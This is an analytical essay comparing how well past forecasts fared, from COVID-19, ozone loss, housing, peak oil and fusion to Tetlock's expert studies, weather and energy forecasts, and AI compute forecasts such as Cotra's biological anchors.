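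Chess would have suited this test well because players have ratings. Simon and Newell could have said that a program would need to play at master level by about 1963 to become champion by 1967. According to the preface to a book on the subject, reproduced in *ComputerChess History*, only the best computers had reached master level by the early 1980s. Programs were therefore still below that level about ten years after the 1967 deadline. By around 1990 the best programs were occasionally beating top grandmasters, and the preface describes victory over the champion as "in sight". A forecast made then from measured progress would have been much more likely to get the date right.

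Bakun and Lindh named possible warning signs. Identical small earthquakes had come 17 minutes before the main shocks of 1934 and 1966, and an irrigation pipe across the fault had broken nine hours before the 1966 shock. They described two theories of how earthquakes start, one in which the fault has to slip slowly before it breaks and one in which it doesn't. They planned for strainmeters and a laser that could detect a change of about a millimetre over several kilometres. The 2004 earthquake came without any obvious warning. This was more informative than the missed deadline because it counts against the theory that requires slow slip, or at least against slow slip large enough to measure.

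A sign that a forecast is coming true is useful only if it tests the doubtful step in the argument. If Hinton had chosen high scores on image-reading tests as his sign, CheXNet would have seemed to confirm his forecast within a year, but those scores were likely whether or not radiologists kept their jobs. Better signs would have been falling pay, fewer training positions, or hospitals letting software issue reports without a doctor's signature. By 2021, pay and the number of training positions would have given students reason to ignore his advice, and hospitals had hardly begun to let software issue unsigned reports.

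## Five well-known episodes compared feature by feature

An explanation that fits one episode often fails on the next, so this section compares five episodes on the same features. In four of them, there was a causal argument for expecting change, but the record gave little cause for concern. The new virus had killed few people, nobody had measured a loss of ozone, American house prices had not fallen sharply nationwide since the 1930s, and US oil output had been growing for almost a century. In the fifth, there was a causal argument for expecting fusion power, but the record was a series of missed dates.

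### The episodes in brief

On 31 January 2020 three researchers in Hong Kong published an estimate that COVID-19 infections in Wuhan were doubling every 6.4 days. Zucker reports in *Against "Nothing Ever Happens"* that the news site Vox tweeted the same day that the virus would not become a deadly pandemic. The United States had only about ten known cases, which reassured some Americans. At the Wuhan rate, ten cases become about 170,000 in 90 days. By the end of April the country had confirmed more than a million, partly because most early infections had gone undetected. In mid-March a team at Imperial College London calculated that about 510,000 people in Britain would die if nobody did anything to slow the virus. Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021), in *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, surveyed 140 British experts that April. The experts'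 median forecast was 30,000 deaths in the UK by the end of the year, and the official count was 75,346.

The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. These gases hardly break down until they reach the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light frees their chlorine. The chlorine then destroys ozone in two steps:

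$$\text{Cl} + \text{O}_3 \rightarrow \text{ClO} + \text{O}_2, \qquad \text{ClO} + \text{O} \rightarrow \text{Cl} + \text{O}_2$$

The chlorine atom comes out unchanged, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Between 1976 and 1984, estimates of the eventual ozone loss in reports from the US National Academy of Sciences ranged from 2% to more than 16%. In May 1985, three British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third in about a decade, a drop no model had predicted. Researchers soon traced the loss to ice clouds that form in the very cold polar stratosphere, where reactions on the ice turn harmless chlorine compounds into destructive ones.

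US house prices rose by 72% after inflation between early 1997 and early 2005 on one index and by 41% on another, according to Gerardi, Foote and Willen's *Reasonable People Did Disagree*. The economist Dean Baker called this a bubble in 2002 because prices had risen much faster than rents. Karl Case and Robert Shiller saw signs of one in some cities in 2003, Paul Krugman wrote of a coastal bubble in August 2005, and the investor John Paulson bet against risky mortgages in 2006. The pessimists argued that buyers were paying more because they expected prices to keep rising. In Case and Shiller's survey, buyers in the San Francisco area expected gains of 15.7% a year for ten years, enough to more than quadruple a house's price. Prices began to fall in 2006 and dropped by about 30% in three years.

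The housing optimists had a mechanism too. In 2005 Charles Himmelberg, Christopher Mayer and Todd Sinai reasoned that the price of a house, P, should equal its yearly rent, R, divided by the yearly cost of owning it, u, as a share of the price:

$$P = \frac{R}{u}$$

The cost u includes interest, taxes, upkeep and risk, minus the expected rise in the price. If lower interest rates cut u from 5% to 4%, the price should rise by a quarter, even without a bubble. But u falls just as much when buyers expect prices to rise an extra percentage point a year, so the same equation can describe a bubble. Himmelberg and his colleagues set expected gains at each city's long-run average and found little evidence of a bubble.

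In *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels* (1956), the Shell geologist M. King Hubbert forecast when US oil output would peak. The area under a graph of yearly output equals the total amount of oil ever produced, so Hubbert took an estimate of that total and drew a curve that enclosed the matching number of grid squares. With 150 billion barrels, the curve had to peak in about 1965, and with 200 billion, in about 1970. Output peaked in 1970 at 3.5 billion barrels, compared with the 3 billion he had forecast, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *World peak oil production still years away*. Decades later, companies learned to extract oil from shale by fracturing the rock, and in 2018 US output passed the 1970 record. Hubbert also expected world output to peak in about 2000, at two and a half times the 1950s rate. In 2014, world output was more than 30 billion barrels, about five times the 1950s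 rate, according to Science News' *The Oracle of Oil*.

Fusion power would come from joining light atomic nuclei, the process that heats the sun. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review*, it was apparent by the 1970s that fusion power was possible but very hard. *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?* (Takeda, Keeley and Managi, 2023) collects statements about its arrival published between 1985 and 2022. One from 2005 gave 2025 as the target date for a demonstration plant, and that year passed without one. Takeda and colleagues conclude that expectations have improved. Their figures put fusion 19.3 years away in 1993, 28.3 in 2003, 27.8 in 2013 and 17.8 in 2023. These imply arrival dates of 2012, 2031, 2041 and 2041, so the expected date slipped by 29 years between 1993 and 2013 and then did not change over the next decade. The evidence is rough, because several of the statements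 only repeat the joke that fusion is always 30 or 50 years away.

### The features side by side

For COVID-19, the table scores the warning of rapid spread; for housing, the pessimists' forecasts; for Hubbert, the 200-billion-barrel forecast of US output; and for fusion, the predicted dates for a first power plant.

| Episode | Mechanism well measured? | Horizon short for the system? | Growth calculated? | Feedbacks included? | Did forecasters gain from their number? | Result |
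|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | Partly: the growth rate, but not the number infected | No: three months, or 14 doublings | Yes | Partly: some models included changes in behaviour | No: they risked looking alarmist | Direction, date and form right; size hard to score |
| Ozone | Partly: reactions between gases, but not on ice | Yes: 11 years, for gases that last 50 to 100 | Partly: a steady build-up | Partly: chemical ones, but not new laws | No: industry attacked them | Direction right; over Antarctica, size too small, date too late and form wrong |
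| Housing | No: nobody could measure the "right" price | Yes: up to four years, in a cycle of about ten | No: they compared prices with rents or past trends | Yes: buyers' expectations | Mixed: investors gained only if right | Direction right; size right for some; date up to four years early; form partly wrong |
| Hubbert | Partly: past output, but not future reserves | Yes: 14 years, under two doublings | Yes | No: neither prices nor new techniques | No: the forecast was unwelcome | Direction and date right for 1970; size 14% too low; form wrong after shale |
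| Fusion | Partly: the reaction, but not the engineering | No: decades, or one or two generations of machines | Sometimes | No: funding cuts | Yes: early dates helped to win funding | Date wrong; size and form still open |

The entries on horizon depend most on the choice of unit. COVID-19 has the shortest horizon of the five in calendar time but the longest in doublings, because fusion researchers have built only a few generations of large machines since the 1970s. Doublings seem the better unit for an epidemic because errors in the starting count and growth rate multiply with each doubling.

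"Partly" is also a compromise as a description of how well people had measured COVID-19. *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* cites two studies of short-term forecasts in which people predicted COVID-19 cases better than models did, but predicted deaths worse. This would make sense if the models captured the fairly stable link between infections and later deaths but missed changes in behaviour, which people could follow in the news.

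The uncertain quantity in Hubbert's forecast was the amount of oil. He estimated 150 billion barrels for the United States, which gave the wrong date for the peak. He described the 200-billion case as a test of what would happen if his estimate was too low, and AAPG Explorer's *Hubbert's Curve Piqued Interest* calls the extra 50 billion arbitrary. Adding a third more oil delayed the peak by only five years on Hubbert's hand-drawn curves. On a symmetrical curve the delay would be about eight years, because half of the extra oil, 25 billion barrels, would be pumped before the peak at 3 billion barrels a year.

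Fusion did have a calculated growth rate. The standard measure of performance, which combines a plasma's density, temperature and ability to hold heat, doubled roughly every two years from about 1970 to the late 1990s, but most published dates for fusion power were not based on that rate. Funding counts as a feedback because missed dates make governments less willing to pay, which causes more delay. A 1976 US government plan projected a demonstration reactor by about 1990 under its largest budget and none under its smallest, and Congress provided less than the smallest. A researcher quoted in Gizmodo's *Why Is Fusion Energy Always 10 Years Away* still expects progress in proportion to funding. Dates that depended on more money than Congress provided were therefore conditional forecasts, though few people repeated the condition.

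Incentives are hard to code because forecasters rarely admit to them. Zucker recounts one exception, from March 2020, when the Vox reporter Kelsey Piper admitted that she had told her family in early February to plan for quarantine but had been more cautious in print, because she didn't want to sound alarmist or get ahead of health officials. Hubbert worked for an oil company and told its industry that growth would end. *M. King Hubbert, “Peak Oil,” and U.S. Energy Policy* describes his forecasts as unwelcome and traces his long conflict with Vincent McKelvey of the US Geological Survey. But Hubbert also used the coming decline to argue for nuclear energy, so a critic could say he had a cause to promote.

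Imperial's figure of 510,000 deaths assumed that people would not change their behaviour. They did, so the figure can't be compared directly with the actual number of deaths. Paulson and a colleague calculated that house prices would have to fall by almost 40% to return to their trend, fairly close to the 30% fall that followed. Krugman was right about the direction of prices but expected bubbles only on the coasts, where building is difficult. According to Gerardi and colleagues, some of the wildest price swings came in Phoenix and Las Vegas, which had plenty of land and were building on it.

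### A counterexample to each explanation

Housing is the clearest case of a failed forecast whose mechanism was well measured. In August 2005, analysts at the investment bank Lehman Brothers estimated the losses on subprime mortgages, which are loans to borrowers with poor credit. Foote reproduces their figures. If house prices fell by 5% a year, a case the analysts called "meltdown" and gave a 5% probability, investors would lose 17.1% of their money. If prices stayed flat, which they gave a 15% probability, investors would lose 11.1%. In the three more optimistic cases, the losses were between 1% and 6%. The probability-weighted expected loss was therefore at most about 7%.

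House prices then fell faster than in the meltdown case, and by 2012 the expected loss on similar loans was about 22%. Foote considers this consistent with the link between prices and losses in Lehman's table. The mechanism would have passed a test after the fact, and the forecast failed because of one input, house prices, for which the analysts had no good model. The pessimists had no good model of prices either, but they were right about the direction. The missed date at Parkfield similarly shows that measurements help only if they cover the uncertain step.

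Recchia and colleagues report that Germans surveyed in mid-March 2020 gave a median forecast of German COVID-19 deaths for the whole year that the actual toll passed within 16 days. Their forecast failed over a short horizon, while climate projections were accurate over decades and warnings about COVID-19 were right about a pandemic 14 doublings ahead. Defenders of the short-horizon explanation can reasonably answer that 16 days was a long time in an epidemic whose death toll was doubling every few days. But that answer makes "short" mean something different in each system, and someone who picks the unit after seeing the result can make almost any case fit.

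Calculating exponential growth worked best for COVID-19, where the small number of cases would otherwise have seemed reassuring. Ehrlich also calculated population growth correctly but still got the famines wrong. Hubbert noted that US oil output had doubled every 8.7 years between 1880 and 1930 and that ten more doublings would multiply it by a thousand, so the growth had to stop. He also needed an estimate of the total oil to predict when output would peak.

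Hubbert's forecast is the best counterexample to the view that including feedbacks separates successful forecasts from failed ones. He left out the effect of prices and thought that better recovery methods would slow the decline after the peak without delaying the peak itself. The peak date he gave for his larger estimate of total recoverable oil was still right. Higher prices and new techniques had little effect on output within 14 years but a very large one after 50, so the omission ruined his long-range forecast but not his near-term one. Conversely, Himmelberg and his colleagues used an equation for the cost of owning a house that was more complete than the simple comparison of prices with rents, and it led them to the wrong conclusion.

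Incentives can't explain why the British experts' forecasts were too low by more than half. The experts were answering a research survey, and it is hard to see what they would have gained by giving a low number. The role of incentives is less clear for the banks. Löffler (2009) argues that standard risk models were adequate, but risk managers didn't use them or were overruled by their superiors, which suggests someone preferred not to know the risks. Gerardi and colleagues doubt any plausible statistical model would have predicted a 30% fall in three years. Foote adds that mortgage-market insiders lost the most in the crash, which would be odd if they had known their forecasts were wrong.

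### Why five cases cannot decide

A single counterexample is enough to reject a claim that one feature always brings success or failure, but five cases are far too few to measure how much each feature matters. Even if every "partly" became a yes or a no, five features would allow 2⁵, or 32, combinations, and five episodes can cover at most five of them. That leaves at least 27 combinations for which a rule could predict either success or failure, so at least 2²⁷, or about 134 million, different rules would fit the five episodes perfectly.

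Some simple rules will also fit the table by luck. Fusion is the only episode in which forecasters clearly benefited from the number they predicted, and the only one in which the main prediction has not come true in any form. This match is consistent with the explanation from incentives, but it could be a coincidence. If coin flips had decided every yes and no in the table, any one feature would match the results in all five rows one time in 32, and at least one of the five features would do so about 15% of the time. Scoring results separately by direction, size, date and form gives each feature more chances to match.

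The features also tend to occur together. Weather forecasters have daily measurements, short horizons and quick corrections, while fusion researchers have almost none of these, so comparing the two can't show which feature matters. Comparing forecasts within one system is more informative, as with the UN's population projections for adults and for children not yet born.

The fusion record also raises the question of when to score a case. Physics Today's *Fusion Power's Future* notes that people used to tell the same joke about electric rocket engines, which now propel hundreds of spacecraft. Someone who had scored that technology during its long delay would have recorded it as a failure.

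Knowing the outcome may also affect how coders judge the features. A coder working in 1984, when the National Academy had just cut its estimate of ozone loss to between 2% and 4%, might have written that the chemistry was well measured and the original warning exaggerated. A year later, the same coder would have known to ask about the role of ice. In 2005, Hubbert's forecast for the United States looked like a clear success, and few coders would have marked it down for leaving out new techniques. A fairer table would need coders who used only documents written before the outcome and did not know which episodes had become famous.

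## Forecasters' records and incentives

Hindsight is less of a problem when researchers collect forecasts before anyone knows the outcomes. The psychologist Philip Tetlock did this for about 20 years and reported the results in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. According to WNYC Studios' *the guessing game*, he followed 284 experts from politics, universities, business and journalism.

Each question had three possible outcomes, and the experts divided ten points among them to show how likely they thought each one was. Collins, in *Expert Political judgment*, gives the example of whether economic growth would be below 1.75%, above 3.25% or in between. Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* counts 28,000 predictions and WNYC Studios more than 82,000, probably because the larger figure includes all three probabilities for each question.

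### Experts against simple rules

The average expert did slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than a rule that predicted more of the same. Tetlock also compared experts by how they reasoned. He called them "hedgehogs" if they explained events with one big idea, and "foxes" if they combined several ideas and doubted their own conclusions. *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* lists the scores, where higher is better.

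| Forecaster or rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Statistical models fitted to several past series | 0.070 |
| Cautious extrapolation of each case's own trend | 0.035 |
| Aggressive extrapolation of each case's own trend | 0.025 |
| Foxes | 0.015 |
| Base rates from the forecast period itself | 0.000 |
| Random guessing | −0.010 |
| Hedgehogs | −0.025 |
| Base rates from the recent past, narrow reference class | −0.025 |
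| Base rates from the recent past, broad reference class | −0.045 |

Hedgehogs, experts who rely on a single theory, did worst on long-range forecasts in their own speciality. One explanation is that they can use their extra knowledge to defend the theory. Whether experts were on the political left or right made no significant difference.

These results count against relying on a single mechanism, but not against causal reasoning in general, since foxes also reasoned about causes. The results do not favour base rates either. The base rates a forecaster could have known in advance scored no better than the hedgehogs, possibly because the end of the Cold War changed how often such events happened. The rules that beat the foxes extrapolated from recent data on the case being forecast.

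### Hard questions and rare events

The economist Bryan Caplan objected that Tetlock's questions made experts look worse than they are. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, explains that random guessing benefited because the questions were hard and had only plausible answers. Suppose instead that one of three outcomes is absurd and the other two are equally likely. An expert who rules out the absurd one and splits her probability evenly between the others gets a Brier score, summed over the outcomes, of 0.50, which is better than the 0.67 for random guessing. Enough questions like that would make her look skilled, even if she knew nothing else. Collins adds that Berkeley undergraduates did terribly on Tetlock's questions, so expertise helped. But the objection doesn't explain why experts did worse than simple extrapolation, which was scored on the same questions.

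A later tournament was also selective in its questions. From 2011 to 2015, the US intelligence research agency IARPA had five teams forecast world events, and a team led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers won. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that most questions were about events between a month and a year ahead, and that the organizers chose questions for which a reasonable probability was between 10% and 90%. The results therefore provide little evidence about forecasts of unlikely disasters or of events decades away.

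Defenders of hedgehogs also argue that average scores undervalue a rare, important call. In an invented example, a market crashes once in 20 years. Every year, a hedgehog gives a 20% chance of a crash and a fox gives 2%. The fox has the better average Brier score, 0.048 to the hedgehog's 0.070 (lower is better). But if insurance costs $1 a year and pays $30 in a crash, it is worth buying whenever the chance of a crash is above 3.3%. The hedgehog therefore buys it every year and ends up $10 ahead after 20 years, while the fox never buys it.

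This is a good argument for considering a forecast's purpose, but it works only if the losses from false alarms are small. If the insurance paid $15, the hedgehog would lose $5. Tetlock accepted that hedgehogs sometimes make spectacular correct calls, but found that these came with many false alarms.

### Outdated assumptions

In his 1978 book *Forecasting*, the political scientist William Ascher examined fifty years of expert forecasts of population, the economy, energy, transport and technology in the United States. He concluded that accuracy depended mainly on a forecast's core assumptions, such as whether families would keep having fewer children. The sophistication of the method mattered much less, because a method only works out what the assumptions imply.

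Ascher used the term "assumption drag" for the habit of keeping assumptions after events have made them outdated. For example, American demographers grew used to low birth rates in the 1930s, and many kept forecasting them after the postwar baby boom had begun. Newer forecasts tended to be more accurate because they started from more recent assumptions. This supports the explanation that forecasts succeeded because their horizons were short, but the advantage comes from up-to-date information, and a forecaster can lose it by reusing old assumptions.

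An energy study by the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, a research centre near Vienna, illustrates his point about method. The study took several years and cost millions of dollars. Will Keepin, a visiting scholar, then reproduced its results almost exactly with a hand calculator and some of its main input assumptions. The complex models had therefore added very little to the team's initial assumptions.

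### Energy use in the year 2000

*What Can History Teach Us* (Craig, Gadgil and Koomey, 2002), a review of old forecasts of US energy use, includes Keepin's calculation. The US used about 103 exajoules in 2000, less than almost every forecaster in the 1970s had thought plausible.

| Forecast for 2000 | Exajoules | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Resources for the Future, 1963, middle projection | 141 | +37% |
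| US government, 1972 | 201 | +95% |
| US government, revised 1975 | 172 | +67% |
| Hudson and Jorgenson, 1979 | 168 | +63% |

The 1972 forecast assumed that energy use would keep growing by 3.6% a year along with the economy. That rate implies a starting level of about 75 exajoules, so a forecast of "no change" would have been only 27% too low. Energy use had grown with the economy for decades, but that link ended after the Arab oil embargo of 1973, when Americans began to use energy more efficiently.

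Edward Hudson and Dale Jorgenson used a more elaborate model, which estimated from past data how people respond to prices and incomes. They expected oil to cost about $25 a barrel and electricity about 6 cents a kilowatt-hour in 2000 dollars, both close to the actual averages for that year. Their forecast was still 63% too high, which suggests that the error came more from the mechanism than from the price inputs. Alan Sanstad and colleagues found that models of this type reproduce actual energy use only when given prices several times higher than the real ones. They attribute this to the models' failure to represent how new technology develops in response to events.

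The 1963 forecast looked 37 years ahead and the 1979 forecast 21, yet the 1963 forecast had the smaller error. This does not fit well with the view that success depends on a short horizon, but the 1963 team was partly lucky. It expected slow, steady growth, which was too low for the 1960s and too high for the years after the embargo. The two errors offset each other, so the team's forecast for 1980 was almost exactly right.

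Amory Lovins, an energy efficiency campaigner, made the closest forecast of total energy use in 2000. He based his 1976 scenario on many engineering calculations of how much energy people could save. But he expected energy use to be falling by 2000, and it actually rose by 1.7% a year in the 1990s. He also expected renewable sources to supply about a quarter of the total, and they supplied 7%. His success on the total therefore only partly supports his account of how the country would get there.

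California state officials made a narrower forecast with a better mechanism. By the late 1970s almost every household in the Sacramento Valley had air conditioning, so the officials reasoned that demand from new air conditioners would soon level off. This was part of their correct forecast that growth in electricity use would slow. Extrapolating from past growth would have missed this limit on new demand, and the officials could measure how close households were to it.

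Experts judged energy studies partly by whether they liked the conclusions. In a survey of nearly 200 specialists, those who favoured nuclear power and economic growth gave the quality of Lovins's work an E, the lowest grade, while those more concerned about the environment gave it an A−. Forecasters rarely check their old work, according to *Improving Long-Range Energy Modeling* (Koomey, Craig and colleagues, 2003), so the outcomes did little to settle such disagreements.

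### Forecasts with a political purpose

An error in a convenient direction is weak evidence that incentives changed a forecast, because honest forecasters make such errors too. The evidence is stronger when someone who was there describes the motive, or when forecasts change as the rewards change.

Within a month of the 1973 embargo, President Nixon announced a plan to end US oil imports by 1980, with a graph showing the path to zero. One of the energy review's three authors, who worked in Washington at the time, says the graph was a sketch to support a policy goal, with little or no analysis behind it. Imports were higher in 1980 than in 1973. The numbers clearly came from a political need, although they were closer to a target than to a forecast.

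The case of the US Atomic Energy Commission is less clear. Its 1962 report projected strong growth in electricity demand, and Craig and colleagues describe the report as a way to sell nuclear power plants. But the projection extended the growth rates of the time, as an honest forecaster might also have done.

Incentives can also determine which forecasts people hear, without changing the forecasts themselves. In 1977 President Carter's administration declassified and publicized most of a CIA study that supported its energy plan. The CIA analysts had not known the administration would use their study this way.

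### A 20% chance of rain

Rain forecasts are a better test because there are so many of them. In *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, Bickel and Kim (2008) compared 169,163 forecasts from the Weather Channel, a commercial broadcaster, with the weather at 42 U.S. locations. When the company forecast a 20% chance of rain for the same day, it rained only 5.5% of the time.

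Weather forecasters may have a commercial motive to overstate the chance of rain, because people blame the forecaster when they get wet but soon forget a picnic they cancelled needlessly. *The weatherman is not a moron* (Curry, 2012) excerpts an article by the statistician Nate Silver in which Bruce Rose, a former vice president of the Weather Channel, says that the company would probably be in trouble if its rain forecasts had no bias.

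The pattern of errors can test this explanation. Suppose viewers mind unexpected rain w times as much as an unexpected dry day, and the company chooses its forecast to minimize the squared error weighted in this way. If the true chance of rain is p, the best forecast to publish is

$$f = \frac{wp}{wp + 1 - p}$$

If w is one, the company publishes the true chance. For it to publish 20% when the true chance is 5.5%, w must be about 4.3. With the same w, it would publish 74% when the true chance is 40%. But Bickel and Kim found that same-day forecasts between 40% and 90% were about right, so a constant fear of complaints doesn't fit the data.

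Bickel and Kim suggest that an editing tool caused the bias. The company's meteorologists changed the probabilities only indirectly, by editing the description of the weather, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder". Software then adjusted the numbers to match. It seemed to treat all probabilities below 30% as much the same, because they all counted as dry weather. This would explain why the bias was largest for low probabilities. A fear of complaints that applied only when viewers expected to stay dry would also explain it. Rose's remark makes some commercial influence likely, but how much of the bias it caused is unknown.

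The evidence is clearer that the Weather Channel cared how its numbers looked. Sharp (2012), in *tut tut tut looks like rain*, quotes Silver's report that the company avoided forecasting a 50% chance of rain because it might seem indecisive, and rounded to 40% or 60% instead. The data have the gap at 50% that this rounding would leave. For eight days ahead, the company forecast a 40% chance 1,255 times and a 60% chance 4,082 times, but a 50% chance only 95 times. Staff rarely edited forecasts that far ahead, so the gap was already in the computer's output.

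*Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011), a larger study, examined 12.8 million forecasts from 2008 to 2010. The publicly funded National Weather Service had more skill than the Weather Channel. For next-day forecasts in the colder half of the year, its skill relative to climatology was 0.47, compared with 0.42 for the Weather Channel. But the Weather Channel's average forecast chance of precipitation was now about one percentage point too low, even though its viewers presumably still minded unexpected rain more than unexpected dry weather.

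The public service's average forecast was three to five percentage points too low, even though it had no ratings to protect. Part of this error may come from how its website displayed forecasts. The site didn't show a 0% chance of rain and usually left out 10% too, and the researchers counted every blank as zero. The way an organization presents its forecasts can therefore create a bias that nobody intended.

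*Accuracy of three major weather forecasting services* (Olson, 2014) ranks local television forecasters last. Local stations compete hardest for viewers, so this fits the incentive explanation, but their forecasters may simply have been less skilled. The paper also ranks the Weather Channel slightly ahead of the National Weather Service, the reverse of the larger study's result.

### Growth forecasts and solar power

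The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to governments in financial trouble and also forecasts their growth, and an optimistic forecast makes a loan look easier to repay. When the IMF lent to Greece in 2010, it expected the Greek economy to be about 5.5% smaller in 2012 than in 2009, but the economy ended up 17% smaller. In 2014 the IMF's own evaluation office found that its short-term forecasts for countries with loans were mostly unbiased, but tended to be too optimistic when the loans were exceptionally large.

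Forecasters who made no loans made similar errors. Zidong An, João Jalles and Prakash Loungani compared forecasts for 63 countries from 1992 to 2014 and found that private and official forecasters were equally bad at predicting recessions. Wrong inputs can also cause errors in many countries at once. *Assumption Errors and Forecast Accuracy* (Heinisch, Scaramella and Schult, 2025) finds that standard statistical methods underestimate how much wrong assumptions about world trade contribute to errors in growth forecasts.

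The best evidence of political influence on the IMF's forecasts concerns inflation. Axel Dreher, Silvia Marchesi and James Vreeland studied forecasts for 157 countries and found that the IMF predicted lower inflation for countries that owed it large sums. Governments that voted with the United States at the United Nations also received lower inflation forecasts as their elections approached. Honest error is hard to reconcile with this second pattern, because the forecasts changed with the timing of elections. The link with debt is weaker evidence, since countries with large loans differ from others in many ways.

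The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises mostly rich countries on energy, underestimated solar power for years. In 2010 its main scenario projected that world solar capacity would reach 180 gigawatts in 2024, but it reached that level around the start of 2015. Successive editions of the agency's annual outlook showed yearly installations levelling off, while the real figure kept rising. The IEA replies that its scenarios show the effect of stated policies and are not forecasts. That is a fair defence of one edition, but it doesn't explain why the agency kept expecting growth in installations to stop.

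Critics suspect the IEA of a bias towards fossil fuels. Repeated errors in one direction show a bias but not a motive, and nothing comparable to Rose's admission or the IMF's election pattern is known for the IEA. Assumption drag explains the record at least as well. The IEA's scenarios gave too little weight to a feedback in which more production makes solar panels cheaper and lower prices increase demand. US government projections of other energy technologies also assumed slower progress than occurred.

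Exponential reasoning worked for solar power, since extending its growth rate in 2010 would have given a much better forecast than the IEA's. But the same method produced the failed forecast of 201 exajoules for US energy use. Forecasters needed a reason to expect growth to continue, and for solar panels that reason was their falling cost.

### Daily scores and public fame

Weather services routinely check their own forecasts. In early 2008, for example, the National Weather Service office in Pocatello, Idaho, measured the bias in its rain probabilities over 40 days, for forecasts up to 72 hours ahead. A forecaster there who habitually exaggerated would soon see the bias in the figures.

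Political commentators seldom face such a check. When their forecasts failed, many of Tetlock's experts said that they had almost been right or that only the timing was wrong. Commentators can make the same excuses on television and still be invited back.

This contrast doesn't isolate the effect of incentives, because meteorologists are also corrected sooner and have better models. Tetlock also found that more famous experts were less accurate. Fame may encourage exaggeration, or producers may prefer guests who are already overconfident. To find out which, a researcher would have to compare the same experts' forecasts before and after they became famous.

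## Forecasts about AI that can already be scored

Hinton's advice on radiologists is one of many forecasts about AI that gave a date and can now be checked against what happened. People have predicted what AI systems would be able to do, how much computing power companies would buy, and how much money those companies would earn. Some reasoned from a mechanism, usually the growth of computing power, and others from trends or base rates. The prominent forecasts that AI will cause a catastrophe can't be checked yet.

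### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published a report estimating when AI able to transform the economy would arrive. Her model compares the computation needed to train such a system with the computation a company could afford. Its four inputs are the computation needed with 2020 methods, the price of computation, the money companies would spend on it, and algorithmic efficiency. More efficient algorithms achieve the same result with less computation.

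If everything grows at a constant rate, the waiting time in years is

$$t = \frac{\log(R/C_0)}{\log(s \times p \times a)}$$

R is the computation needed, and C₀ is the largest amount used by 2020. The variables s, p and a are the growth factors for spending, computation per dollar and efficiency. Their product is the growth factor for what forecasters call effective compute.

Nobody knew R, so Cotra took several guesses, which she called anchors, from biology. One was the computation a human brain performs, and another was all the computation in animal brains over the history of evolution. She averaged the anchors, giving more weight to the ones she found more plausible, and got a median date in the early 2050s.

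Scott Alexander reviewed the forecast in February 2026 in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* He relied on John Crox's comparison of estimates from the research group Epoch AI with the inputs to Cotra's model and to Tom Davidson's 2023 update of it. The forecasts for spending and price were close, but the forecast for efficiency growth was far too low, at 30% a year when the real figure was about 200%. Overall, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the predicted 3.6-fold.

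Alexander puts the gap to be closed in Cotra's model at about twelve orders of magnitude. The next table divides that gap by different growth rates, starting in 2020. The forecast growth of computation, 2.8-fold a year, is 3.6 divided by 1.3.

| Inputs | Yearly growth of effective compute | Year the gap closes |
|---|---|---|
| Both as forecast | 3.6-fold | 2042 |
| Only computation corrected, to 3.6-fold | 4.7-fold | 2038 |
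| Only efficiency corrected, to 3-fold | 8.3-fold | 2033 |
| Both corrected | 10.7-fold | 2032 |

The real models are more complicated, but Crox's recalculation moved the date in the same way, from 2043 in Davidson's version to 2030 with Epoch's numbers.

Cotra based her efficiency estimate mainly on one paper about image recognition, in which the computation needed to match AlexNet, a leading network of 2012, had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress because she thought narrow tasks with clear scores were easier to optimize than general intelligence. Her estimate of 30% growth a year implies a halving time of about 32 months. The actual figure was about eight, so 16 months would have been closer but still too slow. Alexander explains that matching AlexNet had become an easy task with few improvements left, while researchers at the frontier still had many to find.

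Cotra had acknowledged that she spent the least time on this input. Most critics instead attacked the biological anchors, which mattered much less. The growth she forecast was so fast that a tenfold error in R shifts the date by less than two years. The blogger Nostalgebraist did notice how little evidence supported the efficiency estimate. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, objected that Cotra had used single values for uncertain growth rates, which made the model overconfident. Her model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median forecast.

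The predicted growth rates can already be checked, but it is too early to check the predicted date. Alexander judges the corrected date of 2030 by whether it matches what informed people now expect, but those people have seen the same growth rates. He also co-wrote a forecast with an even earlier date. His review is good evidence that Cotra chose the right quantities to track and measured one of them badly. It is still unknown whether enough effective compute produces the AI she had in mind.

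### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Some were superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier contests, and others were experts on AI, climate, nuclear war or pandemics. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives results for the 38 of 172 questions that had known outcomes by mid-2025.

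Four of them concerned AI benchmarks. MATH consists of competition problems, MMLU of exam questions in many subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long texts. The fourth was about a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a level AI systems reached in July 2025. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to the actual outcomes.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
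| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts forecast AI better than the superforecasters did, but still poorly. On the Olympiad question, the experts' Brier score was 0.84 and the superforecasters' was 0.95, while a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. The four results are also closer to one surprise than to four, because they all came from the same progress in language models.

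The two groups were about equally accurate across the full set of questions. Both were too optimistic about green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. The superforecasters' caution made them more accurate here, though it had made them less accurate on AI.

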